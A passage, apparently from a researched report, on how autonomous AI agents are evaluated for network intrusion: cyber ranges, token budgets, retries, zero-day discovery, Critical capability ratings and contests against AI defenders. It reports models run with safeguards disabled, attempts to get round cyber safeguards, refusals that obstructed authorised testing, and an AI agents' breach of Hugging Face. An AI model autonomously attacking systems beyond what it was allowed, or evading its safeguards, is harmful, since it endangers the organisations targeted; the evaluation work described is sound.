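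Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10 runs, and for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, so the improvement came without the release of a new model. With only ten runs each, luck could explain part of the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints.

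AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Neither the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 could complete it, but the newer checkpoint did in 3 of 10 runs. Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The table shows the success rate per step that would produce each result if every step in a range were equally difficult.

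| Model and range | Steps | Complete runs | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April checkpoint, The Last Ones | 32 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 32 | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 32 | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, Cooling Tower | 7 | 3 of 10 | 84.2% |

### Where the formula breaks down

The last two rows describe the same model. If it had succeeded at 98.4% of the steps in Cooling Tower too, it would have completed that range about nine times in ten, rather than three in ten. Steps in different ranges evidently differ in difficulty, and a short chain with one very hard step can stop an agent that gets through a long chain of easier ones. In Cooling Tower, both GPT-5.5 and the April checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment, so AISI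 warns against concluding that Mythos Preview is bad at attacking such equipment.

Steps within The Last Ones also differ in difficulty. If every step had the same 96.3% chance of success (p), runs should average p + p² + … + p³², or about 18, completed steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22. The gap is wider among the seven runs that failed. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, which leaves about 18 for each failed run, while the same assumption gives 12. Mythos Preview therefore tended to fail later than it would have if every step had been equally risky.

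The results for Opus 4.6 also fit poorly. Its average of 16 steps implies a success rate of about 95.4% per step, which should have produced about two complete runs in ten. It completed none, though that would happen by chance about one time in twelve. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that progress curves cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot sustain a long effort. If the obstacle is one missing skill, a model that acquires it may suddenly complete several more steps, while a better ability to sustain long runs would probably bring more gradual improvement.

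The most important thing p^n leaves out is that an agent can retry a failed step. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tries at each step would almost never complete a 32-step chain with one try per step. If it notices each failure and can try again, it completes the chain about 5% of the time with two tries per step, 42% with three and 77% with four. These figures are optimistic because they treat the tries as independent, whereas an agent that has misunderstood a server may fail in the same way every time. Still, they show why recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. The security company Irregular tests this ability in attack scenarios that require an agent to adapt and recover from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports an average success rate on these scenarios of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

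Alternative routes help in a similar way. GOAD contains many weaknesses that an attacker can exploit in different orders, and cochise reached different accounts in different runs. If a network has two independent routes to the goal and an agent has a 30% chance of completing each, it has a 51% chance of completing at least one. The weaknesses in AISI's ranges form a sequence, which leaves fewer alternative routes. A real company's network might be easier than those ranges in that one respect.

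### What a larger token budget buys

Retries and detours use tokens, and AISI allows up to 100 million for each run on The Last Ones. Because an agent rereads its conversation every time it acts, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would use up the budget after 1,000 actions. No current context window could hold the full record of such a run, so AISI's harness periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary.

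An evaluation with a small token budget can miss an ability completely. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluation that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete runs for any model, including the one that succeeded six times in ten with a larger budget.

The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly with the time a skilled human would take. AISI estimates that a task taking a human one hour needs millions of tokens, and a task taking a week needs billions. A 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85, so a billion tokens would cost around $850 at the same rate. An agent that needed several billion tokens for a week-long penetration test would cost about as much as the cheapest human testers, who charge around $2,500. This estimate is rough, because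 AISI reports wide variation around the trend and prices differ enormously between models. A 100-million-token run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier.

More tokens bring diminishing returns. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on AISI's self-contained security puzzles, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. So going from 1 million to 2 million tokens helps about as much as going from 25 million to 50 million. About 8% of the puzzles were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

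McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. They treated a model as having levelled off if, at that point, it was gaining less than one percentage point (about a third of a step) per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, but short of the full 32 steps.

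That result may help explain why the strongest model of spring 2026 still failed some runs. The April checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens, so at least some of its failures may have happened because it ran out of tokens. The newer checkpoint had stopped improving, which suggests that more tokens would not have helped it finish its remaining runs. It may have lacked a skill, or damaged its own position earlier in the run.

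AISI and Irregular found a similar pattern when they calculated the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed). On difficult tasks, the cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. Beyond some point it rises again, because most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a mistake it can't recover from or taken an approach that won't work. An agent that recognised such runs early would avoid much of this extra cost.

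An evaluator can also spend a fixed budget on several short attempts instead of one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on tests outside cybersecurity. On a set of expert-level questions, using ten short attempts raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, whose command-line tasks more closely resemble hacking, the gain was only from 66% to 72%. Newer models tended to benefit less, and Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with a single long attempt. Splitting the budget would not work on The Last Ones, because ten attempts sharing 100 million tokens would have 10 million each, a third of the least that any model needed.

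### AgentCyberRange

AISI keeps its ranges private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides an open alternative with eight simulated company networks of 15 to 23 machines each. Of the 156 machines in total, 43 belong to an attack chain and the other 113 are decoys. Each chain passes through three to six machines. In the hardest version of the test, the agent receives only the address of its entry point and has 500 steps and two hours to get as far as it can.

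GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, captured 31.7% of the targets in an average attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15.0%, not counting 12 runs that ended because it refused to continue, and the other four models captured between 6% and 13%. AgentCyberRange gives credit for each target, so an agent could score 31.7% while finishing very few of the networks. GPT-5.5's score is therefore not directly comparable to its 3 complete runs in 10 on The Last Ones. The best agents captured nearly every target on some of the eight networks but never got beyond the entry point on others.

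The time limit may have lowered the scores, but it cannot have stopped every run, because GPT-5.5 used an average of 85 of its 120 minutes. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a map of the network and told it what the weaknesses were, its average score rose to 46.3%. It still missed more than half the targets, so missing information explains only part of the shortfall. The agent must also have had trouble carrying out the attacks or linking them together.

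The failed runs show both problems. Agents spent many steps on machines that had no weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have started with the machines most likely to give further access. Agents also stopped too soon after a success. In one network, they broke into the company's internal wiki, which held the information needed to reach the next system, but they never searched it systematically and so got no further.

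Results also varied between attempts on the same machine. In one run, GPT-5.5 used a ready-made tool against a messaging server and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit and got in.

### Why repeated attempts cost more on a live network

If an agent's results vary that much, an obvious remedy is to run it several times. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1-(1-p)^k. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 97% chance in ten.

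In AgentCyberRange, repeated attempts helped much less than this formula predicts. GPT-5.5 captured an average of 31.7% of targets per attempt, so three attempts should have captured 68% of them at least once, but the actual figure was 43.9%. These percentages are consistent with an average of 13 of 41 targets in a single attempt and 18 across all three, so the repeats added only five. The formula holds for a single target with a fixed chance of success, but the 31.7% is an average over targets that the agent captures nearly every time and others that it never captures, and repetition helps only with the targets in between.

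Each of those attempts also started from a clean copy of the network, because Liu and colleagues' software resets it between runs. In their replication report, *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks? — RCR Report* (2026), Happe and Cito advise researchers who use GOAD to rebuild the whole practice network after every run because the agent's actions are invasive and destructive.

A client cannot rebuild its network between attempts. An exploit that works only some of the time may crash the machine when it fails, and Happe and Cito point out that the crash also prevents any later attack that needed that machine. Repeated wrong passwords can lock an employee out of an account. A second attempt may be less likely to succeed on a network damaged by the first, and the client's staff have to deal with the crashes and lockouts.

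Repeated attempts also raise the risk of damage, by the same formula as the chance of success. If each attempt had a 5% chance of taking down an important service, ten attempts would have a 40% chance of causing at least one outage. A criminal might accept that, since one successful attempt is enough and somebody else suffers the outage. For a client who has paid for a test, the agent's success rate on its first attempt matters far more than its best result in ten.

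By the end of 2026, first attempts had become much more reliable, at least on ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's hardest range, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run. An agent that succeeds every time doesn't need to start again, but it may still fail at individual steps and retry them. On a client's network, any of those failures could crash a server or lock an account.

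## Finding a way in that no test designer planted

In most of the tests described so far, the designers had planted a route, meaning a weakness or sequence of weaknesses for the agent to find. The Last Ones and each of AgentCyberRange's eight networks have one. This is a common way to build a range. The US security company SpecterOps, for example, advertises ranges that check AI models "against known completion paths" (quoted from the site that also hosts Frank's *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI's Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, 2026).

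A planted route makes scoring simple, because designers can measure how far along it an agent gets. It also makes the agent's task easier, because a route certainly exists, however many searches fail. On a real network, a failed search is evidence that there may be nothing to find. Suppose a tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a route exists, and a search would find an existing route 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 17%. A second, independent search that also fails would lower it to about 4%. At some point the tester should stop and report that the network withstood the test.

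The 80% is the hard number to know in this example. A tester who has never thought of the kind of weakness present can search for days, find nothing and be wrongly confident that nothing is there. Agents may be no better at judging what a search has missed. The models Deng and colleagues studied misjudged the number of steps left on a short chain by about four, and this judgment is probably harder.

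Planted routes also tend to link weaknesses that researchers have already published, because designers can plant only what they know how to build and check. The model may have read about these weaknesses in training. The agent still has to recognise each one and exploit them in the right order, which is difficult over 32 steps, but it doesn't have to discover anything new to security researchers.

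If a range has no planted route, a failed run is ambiguous, because the agent may have missed a way in or there may have been none. The people running the test may not know that the range can be solved until an agent solves it.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has no planted route. It simulates the internal network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that SpecterOps helped AISI build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The work took five months, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It included threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack and how) and an expert review of the security design. AISI had meant the range to stay difficult for some time.

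The network has three Active Directory forests, one for the corporate side, one for management and one for research and development. A forest is a directory with its own accounts and administrators, so an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the others.

Several other protections make it harder for an attacker to move between machines. Users log in through a single central service. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, so an attacker who compromises an ordinary computer is less likely to find a powerful account in use there. The machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic to protect it from tampering or eavesdropping. They also run endpoint protection, which is software that detects and blocks malicious activity.

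The models started on a machine with standard security tools and a connection to the network, but they had no login credentials for the company's domains. Their goal was administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, which required recovering the stored, scrambled form of the password for the domain's built-in administrator account. AISI gave them this objective and no other guidance. It also switched off internet access, so the models could not look anything up. AISI probably did this because it had tightened its controls on internet access after an incident in August, as described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

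### Results for the three models

AISI tested three OpenAI models on the range, and the two newest solved it in every run they completed.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released that model on 3 September 2026 and published the safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. In the eleven weeks between those dates, the median time fell by almost two-thirds and the median cost by about 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allows on The Last Ones, so the harder range did not require an unusually large token budget.

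GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that comparing this time with the five months AISI spent building the range, as some news coverage did, doesn't show how long human attackers would need. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot say precisely how much harder.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures make the other two models' successes more informative, because any fault that made the range too easy was presumably there for all three models and so cannot alone explain those successes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the gap between it and the other two opened within a few months. The gap may be smaller than these results suggest, because AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

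The models are also very unlikely to have memorized a solution in training, because AISI had never used Zero Energy before this test and there was no planted solution to leak.

### Research during the attack

AISI was struck by how the two Astra models got in, which it describes as "original and experimental security research". Treating the range as an open problem, the models guessed how the protected services worked, tested those guesses with experiments, and applied what they learned on one system to another. When they lacked a suitable tool, they wrote one or repaired a broken one. The work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals, and cryptography.

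AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range. The earlier ranges may be part of the reason, since an agent that can get through by recognising familiar weaknesses has little reason to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same obstacles on Zero Energy and never got past them, so the models' abilities must matter too.

This behaviour is directly relevant to failures like PentestGPT v2's on PlayerTwo, the machine with the undocumented protocol. That agent could only keep trying what it knew or give up. An agent that can work out an unfamiliar system by experiment has another option, and its experiments help it judge whether a path is worth pursuing.

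The originality of the research is harder to judge. A method that surprises a range's designers may still be a variation on published work, and an agent can reach a known idea independently. Originality matters less to a client than to a researcher, because an agent that can rediscover an obscure technique without looking it up will find weaknesses that an agent working from a fixed list of attacks would miss.

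### What made the range easier or harder than a real network

A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so they did not have to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. AISI therefore treats the runs as starting from assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold. The runs are weak evidence that the models could break in from outside, but the mistake weakens the evidence about what they can do once inside much less. Testers usually start such a test with an ordinary employee's account, which the models did not have, so in that respect they had less help than usual. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

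Two other conditions favoured the models. AISI turned off a group of Windows protections that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive parts of the system, including one that guards login secrets, because they worked badly on the simulated machines. The models' goal was to recover a login secret, so this could have helped them, though some routes to such a secret work even with that protection on. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so an attacker could use weaknesses that those updates would have fixed. Missing updates are not especially unrealistic, since many organisations are slow to install them.

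Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines, with no cloud services. It has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. The models therefore had less to explore and fewer distractions than they would on a real network. But they also had fewer ways in, because old systems are often badly protected and users choose weak passwords or leave them in shared files. Because the network has no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual today, the results are a poor guide to attacks that pass through a cloud provider's login system.

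The goal was narrow: to reach one account. GPT-6.2 Astra found one way to do this, at a median cost of $168. A client would also want to know about the other ways in, which AISI did not ask the models to look for. With a single goal that software can check, an agent also knows exactly when it has finished, whereas the work of a penetration test is open-ended. No security team was watching the network, so the models could experiment for hours without anyone intervening.

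AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so its results show what the models can do but overstate what a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and offers a more permissive version to approved security users through a programme called Daybreak.

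The disabled safeguards are less of a caveat for authorised testing, because a testing company may be able to get the permissive version. Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work, as Claude Opus 4.7's refusals did on AgentCyberRange. SpecterOps (2026), which helped build Zero Energy, announced in November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network to offer Daybreak's testing capabilities to its customers. It therefore has a commercial link to the developer of the models that solved Zero Energy, although AISI ran the test and the NCSC was involved in the review.

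Some conditions worked against the models. Unlike a real attacker, they could not search the internet for documentation and published exploits. AISI says that better harnesses, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could also have improved the results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It therefore describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' abilities, since passing a test does not show how much further a model could have gone. But the results do not give a minimum success rate against real companies, because several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be there.

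### Unplanted weaknesses in real software

Real products avoid some of the problems of a simulated network because nobody built them as tests. Irregular used a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber in its September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra, carried out with OpenAI. Each challenge gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that the evaluators can verify, with no planted weakness or predefined route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

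| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular graded the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be, but the grades do not match the models' results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges, which shows that it has limits, but the grades are an unreliable guide to which challenges the next model will solve.

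Some FrontierCyber challenges require a zero-day, a weakness unknown to the product's maker. Others can be solved by exploiting a known weakness in a realistic configuration, so a success does not always mean that the model discovered something new. But GPT-6 Astra did find and exploit several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. One affected several versions of a widely used open-source database, including the latest, and let an attacker who could reach the server run commands on it. Another let an app with permission only to read text messages alter or delete them on an up-to-date phone.

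GPT-6 Astra found a third zero-day in a common browser and used it to run its own code inside the affected process. Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, a barrier that separates web content from the rest of the computer. Under ordinary settings, a complete attack would also require a second flaw to get through the sandbox.

The two models also differed most on the challenges that Irregular took from real products. On Irregular's short, well-defined tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time at attacking networks and 85% of the time at exploiting weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on both, so those tasks alone would have shown only a modest improvement. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of longer attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was more than double that of GPT-5.6 Sol. It succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that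 no OpenAI model had solved before.

FrontierCyber and Zero Energy each make up for a weakness in the other. FrontierCyber uses real products, but finding a flaw in a database does not require an agent to cross a company's network. Zero Energy requires the agent to reach a distant goal through several systems, but AISI built the network and turned some protections off. GPT-6 Astra did well on both, which makes it less likely that its success on either came from a peculiarity of that test. Its much lower success rate on FrontierCyber also shows that an agent that solves one range every time may still fail to break into other systems.

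### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, calls its top level of cyber capability Critical. Under the definition OpenAI gave in August 2026, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to work unaided to find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in real use and build working exploits for them. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

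In August, OpenAI could not rule out that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and by the time it released the model in September, it had decided that it was. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI later gave both of its GPT-6.2 models the same rating.

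That explanation corresponds to the first criterion, on which the evidence is mixed. Irregular found multiple zero-days but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". SecurityWeek reports, however, that in OpenAI's own tests GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days unaided during an evaluation that involved recently disclosed flaws. It also broke out of a browser's sandbox and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

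The two sets of findings could both be true. "Hardened" can describe anything from a system with a few extra protections to one with every available protection switched on, and Irregular and OpenAI may have attacked different products. A model may also be able to defeat some strong defences but not most of them. But Irregular's results alone would not establish that GPT-6 Astra meets the first criterion, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, because the model left most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges unsolved.

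Zero Energy is evidence on the second criterion, where the case for a Critical rating is stronger. The two Astra models received only an objective, developed their own approach, and carried it through to the end on a network that specialists had built to resist attack. AISI regards its results as support for OpenAI's rating for these reasons. The network was arguably not fully hardened, since some protections were turned off and it had an accidental opening. The opening also meant that the "end-to-end" attack began partway through a normal one. These objections are reasonable, but they would apply equally to GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed and which OpenAI did not rate Critical.

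A Critical rating describes what a model could do in an attack. It does not imply that the model could conduct a penetration test, because neither criterion requires a model to find every important weakness, avoid damage or respect a client's limits.

### Creative exploitation since February 2026

Deng and colleagues' view in February 2026 that creative exploitation was beyond the models then available now looks out of date, though their agent's failure on PlayerTwo gave them good reason to hold it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy suggests that the view was still partly right about models released five months later.

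Models earlier than GPT-6 Astra could evidently find an unplanned way into some real systems, but they failed on a range that specialists had designed to be secure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 FrontierCyber challenges that had no planted weakness, though some of those may have needed only known flaws. OpenAI's agents also got into Hugging Face's systems that summer, where nobody had planted a route. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra took no part in that breach.

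The results from the two Astra models mean it is no longer plausible that language models cannot exploit systems creatively. They did so repeatedly on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra also did so on commercial and open-source products. But GPT-6 Astra failed on 61% of Irregular's hard challenges and on all of the elite ones, so an agent's failure to break into a system is still weak evidence that the system is secure.

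Zero Energy also leaves one part of the original problem untested, which is deciding when to stop. Every successful run ended with a route, so persistence was always rewarded, much as it is on a range with a planted route. An agent that never gave up would score perfectly on Zero Energy but could spend a client's whole budget on a network with no way in. To test that judgement, evaluators would need to include networks that experts believe to be secure, and check whether the agent stops at a sensible point and accurately reports what it tried.

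## Working against active defenders

No security team responded to the attacks on The Last Ones or Zero Energy. On a network with active defenders, scanning a machine or guessing a password can raise an alert. If someone acts on the alert, the agent may lose an account it has captured or the machine it was working from, and then has to redo finished steps. A failed attempt can therefore set the agent back as well as use up tokens. On its spring 2026 ranges, AISI set no penalty for actions that would trigger alerts, so the models gained nothing by avoiding them.

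Active defenders most hinder agents that rely on retries. Without a defender, an agent that succeeds on a share s of its tries at each step and can retry without limit always finishes eventually. If each failed try has a chance d of getting the agent shut out for good, it completes a step with probability s/(s + (1−s)d). For a 32-step attack with s at 70%, the chance of finishing is 51% when d is 5% and 7% when d is 20%. Successful steps can also raise alerts, which would lower these chances, but an agent that could regain access would do better.

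### Automated protection and active response

Automated protection is software that blocks or reports whatever matches its rules. In active response, a person or an AI system investigates an alert, works out what else the intruder has reached, and removes the intruder's access. Large companies usually give this job to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the network.

When automated protection blocks an agent's action, the agent may lose only that action. But a security team can connect the blocked action to a strange login an hour earlier, then change passwords or isolate machines the agent had not yet tried to use.

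Zero Energy had endpoint protection but, Zorz reports, no security operations centre and no human or AI incident response. Some machines in AgentCyberRange also have automated defences, and Liu and colleagues found that agents could get past them. Neither result shows how agents perform when a defender responds to the attack.

Getting better at breaking in does not seem to make a model better at avoiding detection. On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra was better at attacking networks and exploiting weaknesses. This is only one comparison between two models from the same company, and short tasks can't show how an agent would behave during a long attack with a team looking for it.

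### Which tests depend on going unnoticed

Many penetration tests are announced. The security team knows the dates and the addresses the testers will use, and it lets their activity continue. The client wants a list of weaknesses, so it doesn't matter much if the agent sets off hundreds of alerts. Automated protection may still block some actions unless the client exempts the testers. But nobody is trying to remove the agent from the network, so it doesn't need to cope with active defenders to do this kind of work.

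In a red-team exercise, by contrast, the testers imitate a real attacker to measure whether the defenders notice and how they respond. Usually only a few people at the client know about it in advance. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two such exercises with sharply different outcomes. The obstacles to spotting and repelling attacks included teams that worked in isolation, too many separate technologies, and poor visibility into cloud platforms, most of which a list of software flaws would not have shown.

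A red-team exercise can still be useful when defenders catch the agent early, because the client learns that its monitoring works against that kind of attacker. But if the agent is always noisy, the client doesn't learn whether its monitoring would catch quieter attackers, which are often the reason for the exercise.

### Twenty attacks on two defended ranges

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published set of such contests on realistic ranges. An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and usually state-backed group of intruders. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI agents could imitate particular groups well enough to confuse investigators, but they put an AI defender into every run, so the results are also relevant to active defence.

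The researchers ran 20 attacks, one for each combination of five imitated groups, two defenders and two ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. Each defender had administrator passwords, monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. The attacker then had about five and a half hours.

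*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that much of the same team had already attacked both ranges without a defender.

| | Enterprise range | Military range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | One company, about 20 machines | A healthcare provider and a government agency, about 15 machines |
| Time to conquer with no defender | About 4 hours | About 48 hours over several sessions |
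| Ten defended runs, as the researchers counted them | 10 compromised | 9 defended, 1 draw |
| Machines taken per defended run | 2 to 12 | None in nine runs, 2 in the other |

The split is slightly less clear than the researchers' count suggests. They defined a compromise as control of the whole domain or of at least three machines, but in one of the ten enterprise runs they counted as compromises, the attacker reached only two machines, both firewalls. They counted a run on the military range, where the attacker also reached two machines, as defended, explaining that the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

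Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout decided the outcome. On the enterprise range, an attacker with a foothold could move on fairly easily, often by using default passwords or ones shared between services. The military range separated its two organisations, each with its own directory and firewalls, and most attackers never got beyond its outward-facing machines, which had stronger passwords.

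The researchers also argue that preparation mattered more than live response. In eight of the ten enterprise runs, the attacker took over the defender's own software for managing machines because the defender had not changed the preset passwords. Detecting the attacker quickly did not always stop it. The fastest defender noticed the attacker after eight minutes and still lost every machine. On the military range, one attacker guessed passwords more than 80,000 times without the defender noticing, but took nothing.

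The attackers' behaviour gave little evidence of stealth. Scanning and repeated password guesses were the usual causes of detection, and the agents used none of the standard ways of hiding, even when imitating groups known for them. The results table lists four runs in which the defender never detected the attacker, although the text counts three. The defender's weakness may explain those runs better than the attacker's skill does.

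### What the twenty runs can support

The outcome on the military range can't be credited entirely to the defenders, because the attackers had much less time than the undefended attack had needed. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would have changed nothing, since the attackers had no new approaches left and were repeating old ones. The April attacks give some reason to doubt this. One undefended session on the military range gained control of only three machines in ten hours, but a later 22-hour session gained control of all of them. The agent broke through when it recovered an administrator's password that worked on six more machines. A defender could have closed that route by changing the password, so longer runs in June might also have failed, but nobody tested this.

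The defenders look slightly better when similar periods are compared. The April attacker took three machines in its first four hours on the undefended military range, while nine of the ten June attackers took none despite having more time. But active defence might not explain this gap. In an April run, the defender, alias2-mini, put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network, yet the attacker still took nothing in more than four and a half hours.

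Live response did appear to work in another April run on the military range. Claude Opus 4.6, as the defender, detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for about six more hours to get back in but failed. On the enterprise range, the same defender slowed the attacker from about 4 hours to 12 and cut the number of machines lost from 11 to 6. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker took 11 machines in under five hours, about the same as with no defender.

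With only one run for each combination, chance could account for many of these differences. One pairing of attacking and defending models ran for 12 hours on the enterprise range in April, but the same pairing produced a complete takeover in 84 minutes in one June run. The ten runs on each range are good evidence that this attacker did far better on one network than on the other, but we can't isolate the cause because the networks differed in layout, passwords and much else. We also can't use these runs to predict how GPT-6 Astra would do, since they all used one older model in one harness.

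### What a response costs the defender

AI defenders can stop attacks in ways that no company would accept. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested simpler networks of 6 and 30 machines, with an hour for each attack. With no defender, the attacker captured all 6 targets on the small network and 20 of 30 on the large one. When the defending agents controlled every machine, it captured none on either network. On the large network, however, they did so by making every server unreachable, which would shut down a company's own operations.

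Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) penalized defenders for this kind of disruption in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. Their simulated network had 37 machines, and software imitated employees sending emails and opening files. Defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. They received penalties for machines the attacker controlled and for machines they had disabled themselves, with larger penalties for more important machines. The attacker was an automated tool, not a language model, and either took a direct route or searched more widely.

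| Defender, with simulated employees present | Average cost, direct attacker | Average cost, wide-ranging attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Rule-based program | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Best trained agent | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The automated defenders limited the attack but often disabled machines over false alarms, many of them caused by employees' ordinary work. Against the direct attacker, they did more harm than the attack alone would have done. The human operators were much better at ignoring false alarms and kept harm by far the lowest against the wide-ranging attacker. Against the direct attacker, their results were about the same as with no defender. Only five operators took part, so the averages are rough, but the gap between the humans and the automated defenders is large.

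Human defenders on a live network therefore have good reason to investigate before they disconnect anything, which gives an attacker time. An agent that loses to a defender free to disconnect everything might get further against a real security team. It might also do worse, because experienced staff may recognise an intrusion that the AI defenders in these experiments missed.

### A largely AI-run campaign against live targets

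Before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the best-known evidence from live networks was an espionage campaign carried out using Claude. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

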